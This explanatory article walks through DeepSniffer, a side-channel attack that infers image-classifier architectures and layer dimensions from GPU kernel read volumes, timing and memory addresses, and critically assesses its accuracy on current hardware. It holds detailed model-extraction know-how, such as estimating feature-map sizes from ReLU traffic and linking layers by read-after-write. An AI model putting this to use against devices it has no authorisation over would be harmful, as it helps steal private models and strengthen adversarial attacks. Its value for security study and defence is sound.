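# Estimating neural network layer sizes from memory read volumes, and what imprecise estimates still give an attacker

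## Layer dimensions, GPU kernels and memory traffic

Each layer of a neural network transforms a block of numbers and passes the result to the layer or layers after it. In an image classifier, the first block is the picture and the last is a list of scores, one per category. The network's designers choose its architecture, which is the set of layers, their order, how they connect and how large each one is. Training then sets the weights, the numbers (often millions of them) by which the layers multiply their inputs.

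Networks of this kind usually run on a GPU, a processor that does thousands of calculations in parallel. The GPU keeps the weights and intermediate blocks in memory chips outside the processor and fetches them as needed, so a larger layer generally moves more bytes. Anyone who can measure that traffic learns something about the architecture without opening the model file. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing, power draw or memory traffic, that reveals something about a computation.

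Model extraction means copying a network that its owner meant to keep private. An attacker who extracts only the architecture learns all the network's layers but none of its weights. Extracting the weights as well gives a full copy. A less demanding goal is to copy the network's behaviour, which requires only a network whose outputs match the original's on the inputs the attacker cares about, even if the two work differently inside. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing in the blog Computer Architecture Today, considers matching behaviour the realistic aim for large networks. He writes that side channels have revealed architectures on many platforms and the weights of some simple networks, but that none of them scales predictably to models with billions of weights. He also treats the architecture as the part to recover first, since the weights are useless without it.

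Rakin counts DeepSniffer among three pioneering works in the field. Hu, Liang and colleagues first described the attack in a 2019 preprint, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, and presented the revised paper, *DeepSniffer*, in March 2020 at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems. The attacker first predicts the order of the layers from the running time and memory traffic of the programs on the GPU, then works out which layers feed which, and finally estimates the dimensions from the bytes that one simple type of layer, ReLU, reads from memory. The designers acknowledge that this last step is rough, and they pick at random among the dimensions that fit the estimate. Even so, copies built this way raised the success rate of targeted adversarial attacks (small changes to an image that push a classifier towards a chosen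 wrong answer) to 75.9%, from at most 25.5% with stand-ins taken from unrelated families of networks. How closely can memory volumes determine a network's dimensions, and how much does the remaining error hinder an attacker?

### What each layer does to the shape of its input

The block of numbers that a layer receives or produces is a feature map, and it has a height, a width and a number of channels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a feature map of 224 × 224 × 3, with one channel each for red, green and blue. Hu and colleagues work with seven types of layer, which between them covered most leading image classifiers of the time. (The transformers behind language models add others, such as attention.)

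A convolution slides a filter, a small K × K grid of weights, across the height and width of its input. At every stop it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. It has a separate filter for each input channel and sums over all of them to get one number in one output channel; a fresh set of filters produces the next output channel. The number of output channels is therefore a free choice of the designer. The output height is not. It depends on the input height H, the filter size K, the stride S (how far the filter moves at each step) and the padding P (the rows of zeros added at each edge). Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive it by counting the filter's possible positions:

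H_out = ⌊(H + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down, and the width follows the same formula. When the stride exceeds 1, rounding can give inputs of different heights the same output height, so the output height does not always determine the input height.

A pooling layer also slides a window over its input, but it outputs only the largest or the average value in each window. Height and width shrink according to the same formula, the number of channels stays the same, and there are no weights. A fully connected layer treats its input as one long list, without height or width. It has a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers, so a layer from 512 numbers to 1,000 has 512,000 weights. The designer again chooses the output length, which does not depend on the input.

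Batch normalisation rescales and shifts the numbers in each channel so that training goes more smoothly. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Neither changes the shape of its input.

The remaining two types join branches of a network. An add layer sums feature maps of the same shape, element by element. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built their ResNet family around such additions in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A shortcut carries a feature map past a couple of convolutions and adds it to their output. If the convolutions change the number of channels, a 1 × 1 convolution on the shortcut can make the channel counts match. A concatenate layer stacks feature maps of equal height and width, so that their channels add up. In the DenseNets of *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), each layer adds 32 channels to all those that came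 before it in its block.

### One convolution by hand

ResNet-18, the network that DeepSniffer's authors attacked, opens with a convolution on a 224 × 224 × 3 image. The filters are 7 × 7, the stride is 2 and there are 64 output channels. He and colleagues give the output as 112 × 112 without listing the padding, but the formula supplies it. Padding of 2 would produce a height of 111 and padding of 4 a height of 113; only 3 gives

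⌊(224 + 6 − 7) / 2⌋ + 1 = ⌊111.5⌋ + 1 = 112

and 3 is indeed the value in the layer tables of *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023). An attacker reasons in much the same way, with fewer of the numbers given.

The output feature map holds 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, they take up 3,211,264 bytes, compared with 602,112 bytes for the input image. PyTorch's *Conv2d* documentation gives the shape of the weights as output channels × input channels × filter height × filter width. This layer therefore has 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights, which take up 37,632 bytes, about a hundredth of the feature map's size.

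That proportion turns over further into the network. The same arithmetic for one typical convolution at each later stage of ResNet-18, for a single image, gives:

| Convolution | Output feature map | Bytes of feature map | Bytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 3 to 64 channels | 112 × 112 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 37,632 |
| 3 × 3, 64 to 64 channels | 56 × 56 × 64 | 802,816 | 147,456 |
| 3 × 3, 128 to 128 channels | 28 × 28 × 128 | 401,408 | 589,824 |
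| 3 × 3, 256 to 256 channels | 14 × 14 × 256 | 200,704 | 2,359,296 |
| 3 × 3, 512 to 512 channels | 7 × 7 × 512 | 100,352 | 9,437,184 |

From the second row on, each stage halves the height and width and doubles the channels. This halves the size of the feature map and quadruples the size of the weights, so by the last row the weights are more than ninety times as large as the feature map. The total number of bytes read during a convolution includes both, and the total alone is not enough to determine how much comes from each.

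### From layers to GPU kernels

A GPU runs a neural network as a series of kernels, with no separate representation of layers. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* defines a kernel as a function that a program invokes for execution on the GPU, and calls starting one a launch. The designer specifies the layers in a framework such as PyTorch, which launches the kernels needed to compute them. In PyTorch's default mode, the main baseline in *KernelBench* (2025), the framework processes each layer as it reaches it, calling ready-made kernels. Many of these kernels come from a library such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues introduced in *cuDNN* (2014) so that each framework wouldn't have to write and tune its own.

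A ReLU layer is easy to implement as a GPU kernel. Convolution is harder because there are several good ways to compute it, and they use memory very differently. One method copies the patch of input under each filter position into a column of a large matrix, then computes the convolution with a single matrix multiplication. For the first convolution of ResNet-18, the matrix has 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 rows and 112 × 112 = 12,544 columns. That is more than 1.8 million numbers, about twelve times as many as the input. Writing the matrix to memory and reading it back would move nearly 15 MB for a 0.6 MB image. Chetlur and colleagues avoided this by assembling the matrix piece by piece on the chip. Methods based on the Fourier transform must pad each filter to the size of the input, which takes a lot of temporary memory when the filters are small.

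In their 2019 preprint, Hu and colleagues count seven implementations of convolution in cuDNN, among which the software chooses at run time. All of them compute the same result, but they produce different memory traffic. A single convolution can run as more than ten GPU kernels, and a typical network as 65 to 1,500. An observer who sees only the sequence of kernel launches cannot easily tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

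Software can also merge layers through kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one GPU kernel so that the data make fewer round trips to GPU memory (*Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures*, 2025). PyTorch offers fusion through an optional compiler. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, measured the compiler's effect on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. A chain of element-wise operations, a class that includes ReLU, ran 8.21 times faster, and its peak extra memory fell from 192 MB to 32 MB. A block of convolutions and batch normalisations ran 1.12 times faster, with its memory use practically unchanged. Peak memory differs from traffic, but an intermediate result that is never stored in memory adds no memory traffic.

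### Caches and off-chip memory

Even without fusion, much of the data a GPU kernel requests never crosses the memory bus, because a copy is already in a cache on the chip. An NVIDIA GPU has many small processors, each with a little fast memory, part of which serves as a first-level (L1) cache. All the processors share a larger second-level (L2) cache and the off-chip memory. The A100, for example, has 108 processors, 40 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of off-chip memory, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. When a kernel requests a number, the hardware checks the caches first and reads from off-chip memory only if it finds no copy there, which is called a miss. The cache miss rate is the share of requests that miss.

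The read volume of a GPU kernel, meaning the bytes it reads from off-chip memory, thus depends on both how much data the computation needs and how much of it the caches already hold. The write volume also depends on the caches, because a result can stay there for a while before it reaches memory. According to NVIDIA, the L2 cache grew from 6 MB on the V100 to 40 MB on the A100. Either could hold the whole 3.2 MB feature map worked out above. Hu and colleagues ran DeepSniffer on a Tesla K40, an older card that Chetlur and colleagues were already benchmarking in 2014, so the results may not carry over to newer hardware.

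### Why ReLU is the easy case

For most layers, it is hard to work out the dimensions from the number of bytes read. A convolution reads weights as well as its input, and may read the input more than once. Neighbouring pooling windows often overlap, so the same value can be read several times. An add layer reads at least two feature maps. When batch normalisation computes the mean and variance itself, as it does in training, it may read its input one or more times for the statistics and then again to apply them. NVIDIA's *Memory-Limited Layers User's Guide* describes a faster version that reads the data only once, but it works only if the input is small enough.

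ReLU avoids these complications because it computes max(0, x) for each number independently, reading each number once, writing one back and using no weights. NVIDIA rates it at a quarter of an operation per byte, since reading and writing a two-byte number moves four bytes for one operation. If the caches hold none of its input, a separate ReLU kernel working on ResNet-18's first feature map reads 3,211,264 bytes and writes the same amount. An observer who knows that the network stores its numbers in 32 bits can divide the bytes read by four to get the correct size, 802,816 numbers, but assuming 16 bits would double the estimate. Hu and colleagues give the size of this feature map as 803,008, which is 192 too many.

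## What the attacker observes, and how the order of layers is recovered

To get the size of a feature map by dividing a read volume by four, the attacker needs the read volume and must know that a ReLU produced it. Getting the volume is a hardware problem. Recognising the ReLU is hard because the attacker sees a long run of unlabelled GPU kernels, and most of the work in DeepSniffer went into this step.

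Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with physical access to one device that contains the victim model. They have in mind edge devices, which run the network locally, such as the self-driving systems of the time. Many copies of such a device share the same network, so an architecture recovered from one copy helps in attacking the others. The attacker knows neither the network's family nor the software that runs it, and only eavesdrops, without altering the computation. For an adversarial attack, Hu and colleagues add in the preprint, the attacker must also be able to feed the victim model chosen inputs and see its outputs.

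### Electromagnetic signals and bus snooping

The signals that matter to the attacker travel over PCIe, the link that carries commands and data from the CPU to the GPU, and over the memory bus between the GPU and its own memory chips.

In the first scenario, the attacker picks up electromagnetic emissions. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that detected off-chip memory events this way, and conclude that an attacker could obtain the read volume and write volume of each GPU kernel. The attacker could also get each kernel's running time, either from emissions or from a spy program that shares the GPU. The attacker does not learn where in memory the data lay.

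In the second scenario, bus snooping, the attacker taps the memory bus and sees the address of every request, the time it was made and whether it was a read or a write. Messages on the PCIe link mark the start and end of each GPU kernel. All requests between the two belong to that kernel, so adding them up gives its read and write volumes. The addresses also show when one kernel reads what an earlier one wrote.

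Encrypting the contents of memory prevents neither attack. An encrypted feature map still takes about as many bytes to move, and the memory chips need a readable address to find it. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) attacked Intel's SGX, a CPU feature that encrypts the memory of protected programs. The address bus was unencrypted, and they recovered confidential information from the pattern of addresses. Hiding the addresses as well would require a decryption circuit inside the memory chips, which Lee and colleagues consider expensive. On the GDDR5 memory studied in DeepSniffer, addresses travel at a lower frequency than data, which makes them easier to capture.

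### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues ran the networks on the K40 and, rather than attaching a probe, read its performance counters, which are hardware tallies meant to help programmers find slow code. They acknowledge that the counters "emulate bus snooping". In the preprint, they identify the software as nvprof, NVIDIA's profiling tool.

Using a profiler in place of a probe makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. A profiler gives a separate total for each GPU kernel, already matched to the kernel's start and end. A probe would have to keep up with a very fast bus, lose few requests and line up two recordings from different connections. (Profiling can also disturb the caches it measures, which is covered in the later discussion of distorted volumes.) The error rates below therefore show how much an attacker could infer from good measurements, but the experiments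 do not establish whether an attacker could get measurements that good.

The evidence is weakest for the addresses. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues list a trace of memory requests among the information that nvprof supplied. In the 2020 paper, they list only running times, read volumes and write volumes. A counter records the number of requests but not their addresses, and neither version explains how the team collected the addresses. The team also did not record any electromagnetic signals for the first scenario.

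Other groups have since taken physical measurements of GPUs. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that use timing, power or electromagnetic signals. Besides DeepSniffer, it lists four attacks, published between 2021 and 2024, that recover architectures from GPUs. Three identify the types of layers, and the fourth ranks known architectures by how well they match. These attacks look for patterns in a power or electromagnetic trace and do not count bytes, so they support the general idea of the first scenario more than its details. All the attacks in the review also assume that the attacker can practise on a second device identical to the target.

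### Observation on current hardware

Performance counters are less accessible than they were when work on DeepSniffer began. In November 2018, NVIDIA responded to *Rendered Insecure*, a paper that had used the counters for spying. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* support page, drivers from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows let only administrators use the counters by default, though administrators can reopen them to everyone. The restriction stops one customer of a shared machine from using the counters to spy on another, but it doesn't stop someone who owns the device and controls its software.

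Newer data-centre GPUs go further with confidential computing, hardware protections meant to keep even the machine's operator out of a customer's data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the full confidential mode disables the counters because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode leaves them on, but a customer can detect this mode because a GPU running in it fails attestation, the check by which a remote machine proves that its protections are active.

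Physical access to the memory bus has become harder on some cards. The K40 used separate GDDR5 chips, but the H100 has its processor and 80 GB of memory on a single package, so the connection between them never crosses the circuit board. An attacker with physical access may be able to read the weights directly, which removes the need to infer dimensions from traffic. *TunnelS*, an attack described in *CloakLM* (2026), reads the contents of this on-package memory, including the weights, through the PCIe link or a modified driver.

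Other current cards, such as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, still have external memory. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that this card encrypts transactions with that memory in confidential mode. The notes do not mention hiding the amount of traffic, which DeepSniffer needs.

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can cheaply tap a server's memory with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. The first of these attacks, WireTap, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it broke SGX with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. WireTap only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that actively redirects memory accesses (Intel, 2025). Both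 attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind WireTap, attacks the newer DDR5 standard and extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, compared with the roughly $170,000 estimated in earlier work. Intel and AMD do not plan to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because physical attacks fall outside what the product protects against, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice also treats them as out of scope.

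These attacks make DeepSniffer's second scenario more believable but do not demonstrate it. They targeted CPU memory, which comes on removable modules, whereas graphics memory is soldered to the card. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one memory channel on machines with at least sixteen. They altered the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel, and they emptied the caches to force it onto the bus. That is enough to capture a short key, but estimating read volume requires the traffic on every channel, or a reliable way to scale up from one. It also requires caches that behave normally, since emptying them changes the volume.

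TEE.fail does affect GPUs in another way. With a stolen Intel key, the team passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the workload on an unprotected machine. An operator could do the same to persuade a customer to load a private model onto a GPU whose counters the operator can read.

The PCIe link is the more exposed of the two connections. Analysers for it are common in industry, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, and *CloakLM* describes an attack called Hermes that reconstructs both architecture and weights from PCIe traffic. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts this traffic. The company aims to withstand basic physical attacks, including interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, but not "sophisticated" ones. It says it aims to keep data and code from leaking, which does not necessarily cover the timing or size of messages. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis presented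 at MLSys 2026, found one gap of this kind: the GPU encrypts the contents of certain control messages but not the accompanying information about the queue that holds them.

DeepSniffer's assumptions fit edge devices best. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) note that smart cameras, drones and vehicles are often physically accessible to attackers and have little protection against tampering. In a data centre, on-package memory and confidential computing both hinder the attack.

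### Why the order of layers comes first

Suppose the attacker has a clean list of volumes. The formula for ReLU gives nonsense when applied to the wrong GPU kernel. Take one of the last 3 × 3 convolutions in ResNet-18, which has 512 input and 512 output channels. If it reads its input and its weights once each, with nothing in the caches, its read volume is

100,352 + 9,437,184 = 9,537,536 bytes

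Treating this as a ReLU and dividing by four gives a feature map of 2,384,384 numbers. The real one has 25,088, so the estimate is 95 times too large.

Some earlier attacks, such as ReverseCNN, which targeted specialised accelerator chips, calculated the possible layer dimensions first and deduced the layer types from them. Hu and colleagues object that this requires every byte of the feature maps and weights to appear on the memory bus, which does not happen on a GPU with caches. DeepSniffer identifies the layers without calculating any dimensions, so a moderate error in the volumes does less harm.

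The attacker still has to work out which GPU kernels belong to which layer, and no fixed pattern of kernels identifies a convolution. Hu and colleagues found that two convolutions in VGG, an image classifier built as a simple chain of layers, ran as different sets of kernels. The order of the layers was more dependable. Even in Inception, a network with many parallel branches, the GPU finished the kernels of one branch before starting the next, so the layers leave their traces in a fixed order.

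### Five features for each GPU kernel

DeepSniffer describes each GPU kernel by five numbers. The first three are its running time, read volume and write volume. The fourth is the ratio of input to output, which the attacker calculates by dividing the previous kernel's write volume by the current kernel's. The fifth is the kernel dependency distance, which is the number of steps back to the earliest kernel whose output the current one uses. The attacker can get this fifth number only with addresses.

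The first layers of ResNet-18 show what these features can distinguish. The values below are based on the sizes calculated earlier and assume a single image, 32-bit values, one GPU kernel per layer and no caching. They omit running time, which depends on the GPU.

| GPU kernel | Read volume (bytes) | Write volume (bytes) | Input/output ratio | Dependency distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU | 3,211,264 | 3,211,264 | 1 | 1 |
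| Max pooling | at least 3,211,264 | 802,816 | 4 | 1 |
| First ReLU inside a block | 802,816 | 802,816 | 1 | 1 |
| First add layer | 1,605,632 | 802,816 | 1 | 6 |

Pooling is recognisable by its ratio of reads to writes, because it shrinks the feature map. The add layer reads twice as much as it writes, and one of its inputs comes from six steps back, where the shortcut begins. Batch normalisation is much harder to tell from ReLU. On a trained network, it reads the same feature map plus four constants per channel. For 64 channels, the constants add 1,024 bytes, or about 0.1% of the total.

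In the preprint, Hu and colleagues name this pair as a source of confusion, along with some of the GPU kernels that make up a convolution. When they classified each GPU kernel by its own features alone, they got about 30% wrong on average, and more than 50% wrong for deeper networks.

### From GPU kernels to a sequence of layers

When an attacker can't tell which layer a GPU kernel belongs to, the neighbouring kernels often help. Designers of image classifiers tend to follow a convolution with batch normalisation, then ReLU, then perhaps pooling. They rarely place a fully connected layer straight after a convolution, since two linear operations in a row add little. An ambiguous kernel right after a convolution is therefore more likely to be batch normalisation than ReLU, at least in a network that uses both.

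Speech recognition poses a similar problem. A recording consists of many short slices, several slices make up one speech sound, and the likely words depend on the words around them. Hu and colleagues borrowed standard speech recognition tools. The first is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Their LSTM is small, with one hidden layer of 128 cells, and outputs a probability for each of the seven layer types for every GPU kernel.

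The second tool, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), turns those probabilities into a sequence of layers even when the boundaries between layers aren't known in advance. In its standard form, CTC adds an eighth label, the blank, which means "nothing new here". A path assigns one label to each GPU kernel. CTC reduces a path to a sequence of layers by merging identical neighbouring labels and then deleting the blanks. For example, the path "convolution, convolution, ReLU" becomes "convolution, ReLU". Two consecutive convolution layers need a blank between their labels, or they would merge into one.

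Several paths can reduce to the same sequence, and CTC adds up their probabilities. For features X from T GPU kernels and a true layer sequence L\*,

P(L\* | X) = Σ p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p_T(π_T)

where the sum runs over every path π that reduces to L\*, and p_t(π_t) is the probability that the LSTM gives to the path's label at step t. Training adjusts the LSTM to minimise

cost(X) = −log P(L\* | X)

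A made-up example with three GPU kernels shows how the sum works. Suppose the LSTM gives these probabilities, and zero to all other labels:

| | Convolution | ReLU | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPU kernel 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPU kernel 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five paths reduce to "convolution, ReLU". The most likely path labels the first two GPU kernels as convolution and the third as ReLU, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The other four have probabilities of 0.192, 0.128, 0.04 and 0.016. The five probabilities sum to 0.696, which gives a loss of about 0.36 (the negative natural logarithm of the sum). The second GPU kernel can be assigned to either layer or to neither, and the sequence is still correct.

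With hundreds of GPU kernels, there are far too many possible layer sequences to check, so DeepSniffer uses beam search. It extends only the most probable partial sequences at each step and returns the best complete sequence it finds. That sequence lists the layers but doesn't show which GPU kernels they came from. To look up a ReLU's read volume, the attacker must also trace the ReLU back to a particular GPU kernel, for instance through the most probable path. Hu and colleagues leave this step implicit.

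### Training on 8,500 random networks

To train the LSTM on examples with known layers, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, ran them on the K40 and recorded the features of their GPU kernels. A generator built each network from blocks. Some blocks were plain sequences, such as a convolution and a ReLU, with or without pooling and batch normalisation. Others contained a shortcut ending in an add layer, or parallel branches ending in a concatenate layer. Channel counts, filter sizes, strides and padding were also random. The team trained the LSTM on 80% of the networks, validated it on the other 20%, and then tested it on well-known architectures such as VGG, ResNet and NASNet, a network designed by an automated search.

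Because it trains on random networks, the attack does not need a catalogue of known models, but it still depends on the hardware and software. Hu and colleagues recorded training and test data on the same setup, with PyTorch and cuDNN on the same model of card. They also fixed the size of the networks' inputs and outputs, because these rarely change on a given device. They attribute the attack's success to standardised software, whose behaviour an attacker can learn in a similar environment. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim's software would not know which environment to imitate. They saw similar scheduling in two other frameworks, TensorFlow and Caffe2, but tested the full attack only on PyTorch.

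The generator also follows the design conventions that make context useful. The designers acknowledge that handling networks with other kinds of layers, such as attention, would require new training examples.

### Error rates with and without noise

The layer error rate measures how far the predicted sequence is from the true one:

layer error rate = ED(L, L\*) / |L\*|

Here ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the predicted sequence L into the true sequence L\*, and |L\*| is the number of layers in the true sequence. An error rate of 0.05 means one edit for every twenty layers. Hu and colleagues report:

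| Network | Scenario | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Electromagnetic | 0.020 |
| VGG19 | Electromagnetic | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | Bus snooping | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | Bus snooping | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | Bus snooping | 0.068 |
| NASNet (large) | Bus snooping | 0.144 |

Accuracy falls as the connections between layers get more complicated. The sequence recovered for NASNet needs about one correction for every seven layers, though the preprint gives a slightly lower figure of 0.132 corrections per layer.

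DeepSniffer's accuracy comes mostly from using the context around each GPU kernel. Hu and colleagues compared it with a simpler classifier that classifies each kernel separately. As the networks went from plain chains to complex branching, the simpler classifier's error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.5, while DeepSniffer's rose from 0.065 to 0.104. Addresses made less difference. On random networks with both add and concatenate layers, the error rate was 0.12 without the dependency distance and 0.10 with it. On plain chains it was 0.06 either way.

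The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. For ResNet-18, DeepSniffer missed one batch normalisation and added one ReLU. Neither type of layer changes the shape of a feature map, so Hu and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the dimension estimates. A missing convolution would be far more damaging. Their preprint also gives the full prediction for ResNet-34, in which the only errors are two extra ReLUs near the end. Two edits in 124 layers would be an error rate of 0.016, well below the reported 0.040, and they do not explain the difference.

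Hu and colleagues tested how much measurement error the method tolerates by adding random noise to the read and write volumes of the validation networks. The error rate was 0.08 with noise of up to 5%, the same as without noise, and 0.09 with 10%. It rose to 0.12 at the next level (20% in the preprint's text, 15% in its table) and 0.16 with 30%. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to noise, and therefore doubt that dummy traffic would protect a network.

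That reading is generous, because the error rate doubles, although five layers in six are still identified correctly. The test also covers only random noise, which scatters the volumes around their true values. A real probe might miss a whole memory channel or assign requests to the wrong GPU kernel. Such errors would be systematic, and context may not correct them. Even when a layer is identified correctly, an error in its read volume still affects the estimate of its size. If a ReLU's read volume is 30% too high, the estimated feature map is also 30% too large.

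### Connections between the layers

Once the attacker has the layers in order, the next step is to find out which ones feed which. With addresses, DeepSniffer looks for read-after-write. While a trained network classifies an image, it only ever reads its weights and the image itself. Feature maps are different, because one layer writes them and a later layer reads them. For each layer i, the attacker collects the addresses it reads and compares them with the addresses that every earlier layer j wrote. There is a connection from j to i if the two sets overlap:

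ReadSet_i ∩ WriteSet_j ≠ ∅

In the first block of ResNet-18, the add layer reads addresses written by the batch normalisation just before it and by the max pooling six steps earlier. Under the rule, both layers connect to the add layer, and the connection from the max pooling is the shortcut.

A single shared address is enough, so this step still works with gaps in the recording that would make an estimate of volume useless. The caches also hide little where branches meet. Hu and colleagues measured a cache miss rate above 98% for add layers and above 50% for concatenate layers. By the time the GPU returns to a feature map from before a branch, other data have usually pushed it out of the cache. If a layer still has no successor, DeepSniffer connects it to the next layer in the sequence.

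As published, the rule can also produce false connections. PyTorch allows a ReLU to overwrite its own input. The next convolution then reads addresses that both the ReLU and the layer before it wrote, so the rule would connect the convolution to both. Frameworks also reuse memory once a feature map is no longer needed, which can falsely connect layers that are further apart. Counting only the most recent write to each address would avoid both problems. Hu and colleagues do not discuss these problems, and they report an error rate for the layers but not for the connections.

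Without addresses, the attacker can only join the layers in the order they ran. This works for VGG, which is a simple chain. For a ResNet, the attacker can tell from the add layers that there are shortcuts, but has to guess where each one starts.

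## Estimating feature map sizes from ReLU read volume

At this point the attacker knows the order of the layers and how they connect, but not their sizes. Hu and colleagues estimate the sizes in two stages. They first estimate how many numbers each feature map holds, relying almost entirely on the ReLUs, and then split each total into a height, a width and a number of channels.

### The read volume of a ReLU

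A GPU often processes several images together, as a batch. For a batch of N images, with b bytes per number, a ReLU requests N × H × W × C × b bytes, because it reads each number once and has no weights. With a cache miss rate of m, the read volume is

R = m × N × H × W × C × b

Hu and colleagues examined the miss rates of the GPU kernels in VGG11, ResNet-18 and Inception. For ReLU the rate was stable and above 98%, so they treat it as 100%. The size of the feature map then follows from one division:

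N × H × W × C ≈ R / b

If the true miss rate is at least 98%, cache hits make this estimate at most 2% too low. The miss rate depends on the GPU's caches, so it may differ on other GPUs.

The team sets the ReLU's write volume equal to its read volume, which is safe because a ReLU's output has the same shape as its input. This also avoids relying on measured writes, which can miss any part of the output still in the cache when the GPU kernel finishes.

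The attacker must know b to do the division and N to get the size for a single image. Hu and colleagues divide by N in their equations without explaining how the attacker learns it. On a device that classifies camera frames as they arrive, N is probably 1. The sizes Hu and colleagues publish for ResNet-18 are consistent with N = 1.

A ReLU's running time gives a cruder check on the size of its feature map. NVIDIA timed activation functions, the family that includes ReLU, on an A100 and found that the time was proportional to the number of values in the feature map (N × H × W × C), because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. A ReLU that runs for twice as long as another has therefore handled about twice as many values. The rule can fail for very small feature maps, which have too little data to use the full memory bandwidth.

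### Why a convolution's read volume is harder to use

The attacker mostly wants the dimensions of the convolutions, so it would be convenient to get them from the convolutions' own read volumes. *DeLTA* (Lym, Lee and colleagues, 2019) works in the opposite direction, presenting a model that predicts a convolution's memory traffic from its dimensions to help in designing future GPUs.

The model covers cuDNN's matrix-multiplication method. The GPU divides the output channels into groups of up to 128 and works through every position of every image for one group before it starts on the next. By then much of the input has dropped out of the cache, so the model assumes that the GPU fetches the whole input again for each group. The weights come in only once. With q groups, the read volume is

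R_conv = b × (q × N × H × W × C_in + K × K × C_in × C_out)

where H and W include the padding. A single total now depends on the size of the input, the filter size, both channel counts and the group width that the software happened to choose.

The shares of the input and the weights in the read volume also depend on batch size. In the last 3 × 3 convolution of ResNet-18, which has 512 channels in and out, weights make up about 99% of the volume when a single image is read once. Lym and colleagues mostly used batches of 256. For a batch of that size and groups of 128 channels, their formula gives about 170 MB for the input and 9.4 MB for the weights, so the input accounts for 95%.

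Even someone who knows every dimension can predict these volumes only roughly. The model's average error for off-chip traffic was 2.8% on a TITAN Xp card, 6.2% on a P100 and 10.2% on a V100, after the team excluded some layers whose measurements looked impossible. An attacker wouldn't know the dimensions and would have to use the model in reverse to infer them from the volumes.

For convolutions, the attacker also can't assume that every request misses, as they can for ReLU. In GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, Lym and colleagues measured L2 miss rates from 8% to 90% across its convolutions. Earlier performance models had set the rate to 100%. On the TITAN Xp, that assumption made the predicted running times too long by a factor of 1.8 on average and up to 7.

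Some convolution methods add more memory traffic by using a workspace, which is scratch memory for intermediate results. Anderson, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Low-memory GEMM-based convolution algorithms for deep neural networks*, compare the workspace that different methods need. The classical patch-copying method needs space for about K × K × C × H × W numbers. More recent methods need about K × C × H × W, and their own two methods need about C_out × H × W and K × W. For a 3 × 3 convolution on ResNet-18's 56 × 56 × 64 feature maps, these formulas give roughly 1.8 million, 600,000, 200,000 and 168 numbers, respectively.

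The layer is the same in all four cases, and its dimensions alone do not determine how much scratch data passes through memory. Hu and colleagues' preprint lists the workspace as a source of noise because data that a GPU kernel only reads may come from the workspace rather than the weights.

### From the ReLUs to the other layers

One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the size of a ReLU's feature map is also the output size of the layer before it and the input size of the layer after it. If the layer before the ReLU is batch normalisation, which keeps the shape, the size is also the output size of the convolution before that. A convolution between two ReLUs therefore has the first one's size as its input size and the second one's as its output size. Most blocks of an image classifier contain a ReLU, so few layers are far from one.

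Some layer outputs in ResNet-18 don't go directly to a ReLU. The first ReLU gives the size of the max pooling's input, but the pooling's output goes to a convolution and, through the shortcut, to the first add layer. An add layer's inputs and output all have the same size, so Hu and colleagues assign the output size to every branch that enters it. The ReLU after this add layer has an estimated size of 200,968 numbers, so the same estimate applies to the max pooling's output.

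The same rule applies to blocks where the network halves the height and width. In these blocks, the second 3 × 3 convolution and the 1 × 1 convolution on the shortcut both feed an add layer, with no ReLU in between. The read volume of the ReLU after the addition gives the output size of both convolutions.

These steps require the attacker to have found the shortcuts, which requires the addresses. In a plain chain such as VGG, a pooling layer sits between a ReLU and a convolution, and there is no add layer from which to infer the pooling layer's output size. The attacker then has to assume a pooling window and stride, or use the pooling layer's write volume.

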